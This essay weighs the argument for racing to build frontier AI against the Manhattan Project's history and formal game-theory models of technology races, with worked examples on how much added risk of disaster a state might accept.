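Richard Rhodes wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history that many AI researchers admire. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, he said AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He thought there should certainly be laws to contain it, and that similar efforts had worked to some extent with nuclear weapons. He also thinks the bomb limited the power of states by making all-out war between them too dangerous, which is the best case for calling the Manhattan Project a long-run success.

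In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He calls the comparison "admittedly imperfect." His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a widely used operating system. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to eighteen months. Until then, in Ferguson's view, the United States had a powerful cyber-weapon that China lacked.

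Ferguson fears that China might strike first, perhaps by taking control of trade through the Taiwan Strait and of the factories that make the most advanced chips. He therefore wants Washington to restrain itself and agree with Beijing on limits, including a regime to stop models like Mythos from spreading. He also wants companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Yet he distrusts the industry's proposals, and in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) he calls the sudden agreement on pacing "another bad sign".

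The history supports Ferguson's fear better than his remedy. A lead of six to eighteen months is much shorter than the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, and during that monopoly the Soviet Union chose to build its own bomb. Ferguson notes that the superpowers agreed to limit their arsenals only in the 1970s, once the Soviets had caught up. He thinks China has more reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1945.

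Timothy Garton Ash, another historian, calls an "AI Hiroshima" the most obvious analogy for a disaster that might frighten governments into cooperating. He doubts that even such a disaster would be enough. A handful of states kept tight control of nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies are competing for profit and the United States and China are competing for power.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita defends the comparison as an account of people's motives. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), he searched Rhodes's book for scientists' reasons for building something so dangerous, and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Birmingham, warned that an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they added that Germany might be developing one, and that the most effective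 reply would be to threaten it with a similar weapon. James Chadwick, who later led the British team in America, concluded in 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb, and he began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later.

Tallarita expects people to build superintelligence, if it is possible, for some of the same reasons they built the atomic bomb. Similar motives are good evidence of what developers will do, but they don't show that the developers are right. Frisch and Peierls proposed answering the threat of a German bomb with the threat of a similar one, which may not work for AI. A bomb deters an enemy because its owner controls it, but a second superintelligence would offer little protection if nobody could control either one.

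### The two cases side by side

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The US government, with British and Canadian help | Private companies, using their own money, investors' money and debt |
| Goal | One kind of weapon | AI for almost any mental task; several companies aim at AGI and superintelligence |
| Finish line | A working bomb, which the Trinity test demonstrated | None that researchers agree on |
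| Number of builders | One full-scale programme | Ferguson counts about five serious companies, perhaps only two and at most a dozen |
| Secrecy | Almost total; most workers did not know the purpose | Companies sell many models openly but keep weights, methods and unreleased models secret |
| Cost of stopping | Small for the economy, though officials would have had to explain the wasted money | Possibly a stock-market crash and a recession |
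| Use by the public | None | Anyone can pay for access, and some models are free to download |
| Means of verification | Spies, then captured papers, laboratories and scientists | Outsiders can test released models; checking unreleased ones requires access to the companies |

AI's lack of a clear finish line is the difference that matters most for the race argument. The Manhattan Project's scientists could say in 1945 that they had finished. AI companies have no such point, and rivals could dispute any company's announcement that it had built AGI. A developer that cut safety to get there first might therefore never feel able to restore it. That would change only if some level of AI gave its owner a lead that nobody could close, which is premise 2.

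The most hopeful difference is that rivals today can at least examine each other's released models. Rhodes says the Allies could have learned about the German programme only from a spy or another human source, and they had none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside every frontier company. If China also allowed evaluators into its companies, they could check unreleased models too.

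### Does the project's success show that racing works?

Someone who argues from analogy infers that because two cases share a feature, the second will have the same outcome as the first. The argument has force only if the feature helped to cause the first outcome and would have a similar effect in the second case. For example, the scientists who built the bomb at Los Alamos wore white badges, but white badges would not help a company build AGI.

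People who cite the Manhattan Project's success as evidence that racing works may mean different things by success. If they mean that it built a bomb quickly, the race was partly responsible. Rhodes considers the bomb nearly inevitable once physicists understood fission, but thinks the work might have gone more slowly without the fear of Germany. That fear also helped persuade the government to fund the project.

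The race with Germany was only one cause of the Manhattan Project's speed. Martin and Halina say the project also needed mature science, a clear problem, the right experts and almost unlimited money. The work stayed fast even after the German threat had faded. Racing would probably speed up AI less than it did the bomb, since AI companies already have enormous funds and strong commercial reasons to hurry.

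The Manhattan Project shows what a crash programme can do, but it offers almost no evidence on whether racing beats a determined rival, because Germany was not seriously trying to build a bomb. To answer that question, historians would have to study contests between two real competitors and count the losers as well as the winners. The Soviet Union, for example, tried to land people on the Moon before the Americans and never landed anyone there.

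Success could also mean that the bomb made the world safer. Rhodes's view that it prevented another world war is plausible, though hard to prove. But the fear of retaliation would have been just as strong if the first bomb had come a year or two later. The long peace between the great powers is therefore an argument for having the bomb, but gives little reason for hurrying to build it.

The race argument holds only if weaker safety contributed to the Manhattan Project's success, and there is little evidence for this in the wartime record. At Hanford and Oak Ridge, extra caution protected the schedule. The strongest counterexample is the Trinity test, where haste gave Truman his result in time for Potsdam, but waiting for better weather would hardly have let another country build the bomb first.

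Warnings drawn from the Manhattan Project should face the same test. Klare blames its leaders for knowingly starting an arms race, but the Soviet Union had spies in the programme and had begun its own work during the war. A slower, more careful American project would probably have led to an arms race too. Martin and Halina's comparison is also weaker than it looks. The atomic scientists could not decide how to use the bomb because it belonged to the government, whereas the heads of AI companies control their own models. If a government took over AI development in imitation of the Manhattan Project, today's scientists would be in the same position as the Chicago physicists who wrote the Franck Report.

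## The claim that the winner takes all

Premise 2 of the race argument is that whoever comes second in AI loses for good. The main reason to believe it is that AI capable of doing AI research could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close. This could happen, but only if several untested assumptions all hold. In the closest precedent, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and gained surprisingly little from it.

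### From Bostrom to Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought that whether one project could gain such an advantage depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. A lead like that would hardly matter if the transition took decades, but if it took weeks, the leader might finish before anyone else had started.

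Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the winner-takes-all idea to states in a 2024 series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he published the series after OpenAI fired him, alongside the launch of an AGI investment fund. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence will bring a century of advances in military technology in less than a decade.

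Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

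Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. The technology would also have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a country that can still launch a few missiles can still deter an attack.

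Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a gentler version of the claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined. At best, he wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei called the strategy a "current guess" and expected it to be very difficult. He also acknowledged that democracy never achieved the final triumph people expected after the Cold War. The lead democracies held in 1991 faded, so something about AI would have to make a new lead last.

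### How a short lead could grow

Suppose two developers improve their models at the same pace, one of them three months behind the other. The leader then builds a model that can do AI research by itself, and its research speeds up to eight times the normal rate. The follower needs another three months to build such a model. In that time the leader makes

3 months × 8 = 24 months

of ordinary progress. It used to be three months ahead in capability, and now it is two years ahead.

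But the lead in time has not changed. Once the follower has its own automated researcher, it also moves eight times faster and can reach the leader's current position in three months. The leader stays two years ahead in capability only while fast progress continues, and the gap closes when progress slows. To win permanently, the leader must therefore use its temporary superiority to stop the follower, for example by disabling the follower's computers or weapons.

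Eight is an illustrative figure. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), uses an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times faster. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal nine to eighteen months of ordinary progress.

By this arithmetic, a month of testing at eight times the normal speed gives up eight months of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner still thinks the United States may have to slow down by six months at the critical moment to make sure it can trust its systems, and he wants a lead long enough to allow this. With only a two-month lead, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety". He expects a close race to make both sides reckless, and he counts that among its greatest dangers. His argument supports protecting the lead from theft now and using part of it for safety later.

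The leader in the example gains a decisive advantage only if several things are true. Research must stay fast for the whole three months, even though the leader can add few chips in that time. The follower must not get hold of the leader's model or methods. The leader must turn better software into usable power before the follower catches up, and the follower must not interfere. The leader must also keep control of AI that it has had almost no time to test.

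### Objections and replies

New technologies usually spread. In a reply published with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a technological advantage will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have grown since then, but even a company that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase to produce as much.

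Followers can also copy the leader. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Stealing the weights would do more damage. If a spy copied the automated researcher in the example two weeks after the leader finished it, and the follower had enough chips to run it, the leader would gain four months of ordinary progress instead of two years.

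Defenders of the claim reply that a leader could keep its best models private, so that outsiders couldn't train copies on their answers. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that hoarding ideas could preserve a lead even if AI improved gradually. A lead of 3 years at ten times the normal pace of technological progress, or 0.3 years at a hundred times, would be worth about thirty years of ordinary progress. But this argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster. Kokotajlo later decided that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed" and published an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Aschenbrenner accepts the point about theft, warning that China could steal an automated researcher and reach superintelligence first by being less careful.

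Another objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case the extra research speed would buy less and less. Sytsma built a model of two competing economies to find out when a lead grows and when it fades. An important number in it is the rate at which the gap in AI quality grows by itself. The rate is negative if imitation and obsolescence pull the follower closer, and positive if better AI speeds up further research enough to outweigh them. Sytsma estimates its highest plausible value as

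θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software on a logarithmic scale, which means a doubling every six months. The variable m is the speed-up from automated research, s is the share of software progress that matters for quality, and θ is the share of the resulting advantage that survives copying. With m = 4, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.25, the gap grows at a rate of about 0.5 a year and doubles roughly every 17 months. If nothing leaked, θ would be 1 and the gap would double every four months, so good security matters a great deal to anyone trying to keep a lead.

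Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The two economies converged in about a fifth of them. The leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Nearly all of those cases involved AI that sped up its own improvement, and even then the hundredfold gap took an average of about ten years to appear.

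As Sytsma says, these percentages are not forecasts. He let the crucial rate vary evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant assuming that a lead in AI quality reinforced itself in about five out of eight simulations. The model also leaves out loss of control, and it does not show that a richer country could dominate the others militarily. Its most useful result is that whether AI reinforced its own progress mattered more than a few extra months' head start. When investment responded quickly, doubling the head start from three months to six raised the share of simulations with hundredfold gaps from 46 to 53 per cent, but hardly changed the share that converged.

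Power also depends on things other than software. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, notes that an army of AI-driven drones needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would build robot factories, and that hacking might disable an enemy's forces even without such factories. The hacking argument is stronger, because robot factories take time to build, and Aschenbrenner himself says China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If industry decides the outcome, the country behind in AI might be in a stronger position than the leader.

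A rival that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage may also act before the leader gains it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might respond with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Sytsma's simulations suggest why a rival might act early. When AI sped up its own progress, a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer could prevent the hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of cases, even with the strongest measures tested.

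To prevent sabotage, the leader could try to hide its project, guard its data centres and threaten to retaliate. These measures might work, since China would have to risk nuclear war without being sure how close the Americans were. But a large project is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The threat of sabotage might even discourage both countries from racing, a possibility that researchers have studied with formal models.

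### Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters most

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people are wrong to focus on the race to be first. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he explained that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. Spreading a technology this widely usually takes decades, because many people have to learn new skills and many firms have to reorganise.

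Ding (2023) presented the evidence on China to a US Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He divided the indicators in a 2020 global index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion, meaning how well a country spreads and adopts new technology. China's average world rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding compared China to the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led people to overestimate its technological strength.

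If Ding is right, a country would lose little by spending a few months on testing. He told the senators that claims about American regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water". Part of his testimony is out of date, since he put Chinese language models years behind and they are now months behind. His argument about diffusion depends on China staying slow to adopt AI, not on that estimate. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* takes nearly the opposite view, that China appears to lead in diffusion while the United States is ahead in self-improving AI.

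Ding also told the senators that his argument was less relevant to military power, although he and Allan Dafoe had already applied the theory to armies in *Engines of Power* (2021). In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic said that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding doubts this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he reports that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product, but the small team in charge spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor output.

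One reader replied that Ding was not taking seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time. The disagreement is largely about whether people or AI will do the work of adapting. The history of electricity is a good guide if people have to retrain armies and rebuild factories, but a much weaker one if AI can do most of that work. Cyberattacks are the most worrying case because they need little new equipment or reorganisation, so a short lead could matter there even if Ding is right about everything else.

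### What the atomic monopoly won

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For most of that time it had very few. The figures in the table come from the Energy Department's declassified count (DOE 1993) and from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, which gives higher numbers.

| Year | Weapons, according to DOE | Weapons, according to Gartner |
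|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven atomic bombs, none of them fully assembled. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned how small the stockpile was. Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs, and the United States lost its nuclear monopoly before it had that many.

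American officials did try to turn their atomic monopoly into an agreement. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling atomic energy. He feared that negotiating with the bomb in plain view would only increase Soviet distrust. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that his approach might well have led to an agreement that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. This is hard to know, since Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb.

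Truman's government instead proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

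The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the weapons banned and destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed. The American monopoly had not solved the problem of trust. The United States would not give up its advantage until it could verify that others had no bomb, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the United States kept its own.

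The American atomic monopoly also did not stop Soviet expansion in Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb and the United States had dozens. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

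The bomb may still have influenced Stalin. Before 1948 he avoided directly challenging the United States outside his immediate sphere of influence, and his forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. A monopoly can make a rival more careful without making it obey. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

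Commenters on Grace's summary disagreed about whether the United States could have used its advantage more ruthlessly. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and continuing as new bombs arrived. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second view seems more likely because the United States had so few bombs. The American monopoly ended sooner than many American officials had expected, partly because of Soviet espionage.

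Aschenbrenner cites nuclear history as proof that a leader can enforce safety rules on the world. He says the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. But it launched that offer, Atoms for Peace, in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Both came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and the treaty had Soviet support.

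### Why AI might be different

Defenders of the claim have a good reply to this history, since an atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb. An article on deterrence for the Lowy Institute calls the time before a rival catches up the "monopolist interval", and says that with AGI it would be close to infinite for the winner. Another difference is that in 1946 the United States had to produce the fissile material for each bomb slowly and at great expense, whereas the owner of an AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

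Easy copying also makes theft easier. A more cautious article for the Lowy Institute predicts that Chinese developers would follow closely behind any American superintelligence. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States would be unable to keep its monopoly, as happened with the bomb.

A lead in AI might also be easier to use than the atomic monopoly was. Truman could have exploited his monopoly only by killing enormous numbers of people. A government that could disable an enemy's weapons by hacking, with few deaths, might be much more willing to do so. This is the strongest reason to think that a short AI lead could achieve what four years of atomic monopoly did not. Even so, the government would have to trust an untested system to disarm a nuclear power without a mistake.

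The bomb also could not act on its own. AI Frontiers points out that if superintelligence is powerful enough to give a country a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be catastrophic. The strong form of premise 2 therefore makes premise 3 harder to defend.

### Winning a market and winning for a country

People often confuse a company winning a market with a country winning a decisive strategic advantage. A company wins a market when most customers choose its product, but it can lose them within weeks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor showing that its most popular AI model changed nearly every month.

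A successful AI company also tends to spread its advantage by selling its AI to others. Grace observes that AI could become more capable than all of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because its many copies would work for different people. Even a company that kept its best AI to itself would have no army or police. Christiano thought a government was more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources.

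A national victory doesn't necessarily benefit the whole nation. AI Frontiers asks how Congress could oversee a group that controlled an AI stronger than every army, or how a court could enforce a ruling against that group. Amodei's "eternal 1991" assumes that the winning democracies would remain democracies.

The difference between a company's lead and a country's lead matters when a company says it cannot delay a release. If it spends two months on extra tests, it may lose customers to another American company that releases first. That would cost its shareholders money, but if the other company is just as capable, the American lead over China would not change.

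## Models of when weaker safety pays

In formal models of AI races, a competitor can gain by cutting safety while its rival stays careful, but most of that gain disappears once the rival cuts safety too. How much danger is worth accepting depends on how close the race is, how much luck affects the outcome and how bad losing would be.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

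A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, one point seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one by taking no precautions while the other takes them all.

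Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is 0.01 × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by 0.01, so the expected cost is 0.01/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

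s = µ / (e × n).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

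In the first example, neither team gains anything by taking the risk. Each wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but half of the wins now end in disaster.

The danger can also grow when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, both choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak would seldom win by being careful, so it takes risks. If all capabilities are public, the chance is 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the public case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 if e is 1 and 0.6 if e is 0.5.

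More teams also usually mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In this model, premise 4 of the race argument, that cutting safety raises the chance of winning, therefore holds for a team whose rivals do not react. If rivals do react and teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team still wins, and the cuts only add danger. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some precautions at Hanford and Oak Ridge protected the schedule, and a sensible team would take that kind in any race, so the model does not cover them.

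### Luck, openness and the option of slowing down

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's. The number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably the better score wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

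Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting a safeguard then raises the chance of winning only slightly. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness helps on balance. Some rivals learn that they are close and compete harder, but others learn that they are far apart and relax.

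They find both effects in history. In the late 1950s, secrecy let the United States believe it was behind in missiles when it was ahead. But Sputnik's public launch showed two close competitors where they stood, and President Eisenhower hurried a delayed American satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

Their account of the Manhattan Project is less convincing. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and governments spent heavily only after the range had narrowed, which fits the model. But they also present the Trinity test as a case of putting speed ahead of safety, because it went ahead despite Teller's fear that it would ignite the air. Physicists had already answered that fear with a calculation. They also chose these examples to illustrate the model, and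 testing it would require cases chosen without knowing how they turned out.

A second change makes the result more pessimistic by assuming that a team that is behind may run dangerous tests of its own, so the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious, much as countries do too little about pollution that drifts across borders. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, since several companies train and use frontier models at the same time. In *information in risky technology races*, their summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

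In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter rivals, however, a wider gap increases the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this work. Widening the American lead could therefore backfire if it persuaded Beijing that it had nothing to lose by taking the risk.

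Most of these models give each side a single choice, but real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than the companies can advance. When the more advanced company passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

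If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, the companies pace themselves without any law or treaty, because neither wants to lose its future profits. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Suppose racing at top speed raises both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances half as fast. Pacing then costs each company about five percentage points of growth a year. If crossing the threshold brings a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year, both companies are better off pacing together than racing together. Either might still race to get ahead of the other, so the risk at which racing stops being an equilibrium can be higher than 5 per cent.

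Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a company can hide its progress until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. Faster safety research makes pacing easier but does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the companies' own losses from a disaster. Companies that cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down.

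A company can have reasons to take too much risk even without a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure into impatience for future gains, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. The first two would remain if the company had no rivals.

### How much added danger is worth accepting

The following example uses invented numbers. Let d be the chance of a disaster whoever wins, p the chance that the rival wins, and e the loss if it does. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a safe victory as no loss. The expected loss is

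d + (1 − d) × p × e.

Suppose the United States starts with d = 0.05, p = 0.30 and e = 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1925. Skipping some tests would lower the rival's chance of winning, p, to 0.20 but raise the chance of disaster, d. This would reduce the expected loss only if d stayed below about 0.103, roughly twice its original level.

If the rival responds by skipping tests too, p falls only to 0.28, and the cut is worthwhile only while d stays below about 0.061. The acceptable increase in d shrinks from 5.3 percentage points to 1.1, and the rival's own cuts probably account for some of that.

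A larger e raises the limit, as the table shows. In every row, d starts at 0.05 and p at 0.30.

| Loss if the rival wins (e) | Limit on d if the rival does not respond (p = 0.20) | Limit on d if the rival also cuts safety (p = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.076 |

China's response matters here at least as much as how bad a Chinese victory would be (e), which people who argue for racing usually emphasize. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, and expects China to respond, should accept less danger than someone who thinks it would be half as bad as a disaster and expects no response. If China responds, the acceptable increase in danger is between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AI that precisely, so a government could not know whether it had exceeded the acceptable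 increase.

The best objection to this example is that the danger may depend on who wins. Suppose a Chinese victory would bring a 20 per cent chance of disaster whatever the United States did, while an American victory would bring a 5 per cent chance before any safeguards were dropped. With e = 0.5 and p falling from 0.30 to 0.20, the United States could let the chance of disaster from its own AI rise to almost 12 per cent. A careful country therefore has some reason to beat a careless one, though each safeguard it drops weakens that reason.

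### Whether a state would rather win alone

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that a race is happening. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman ask whether rational states would enter one. They accept two assumptions from the case for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous, even for the leading state.

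One danger is that a rival would attack the project before it was finished. Good security would not remove this danger, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The assumptions also make loss of control more likely, because a decisive lead requires AI to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. The third danger is the concentration of power at home.

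Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to any kind of race, which makes their choice a trust dilemma. They give a state 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state that puts the probability of its rival holding back at q expects 10q points from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better whenever q is above one-ninth, so verification would not have to be anywhere near perfect.

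But that result depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race. If it were worth 11, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. States might well prefer to win alone if they thought they could control the technology, and several recent papers give reasons why.

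*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma because states care about how strong they are compared with their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe has no bearing on whether to race. If a rival's AI would destroy a country just as surely as its own, letting the rival go first offers no protection. That reasoning is sound if somebody is certain to build the technology, but not if restraint could lead to nobody building it, which is the outcome an agreement would aim for.

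Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, even though doing so risks human extinction. Katzke and Futerman respond that both countries would prefer an agreement under which neither builds it.

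*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows that which game the states are playing depends on beliefs about the danger. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and changes it in two steps. It first lowers the value of both sides racing, because haste adds to several separate dangers, including war and misuse. It then lowers the value of racing alone, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. Both papers use made-up scores, and only the order of the scores within each row matters.

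| Payoffs to one state | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: after adding the dangers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
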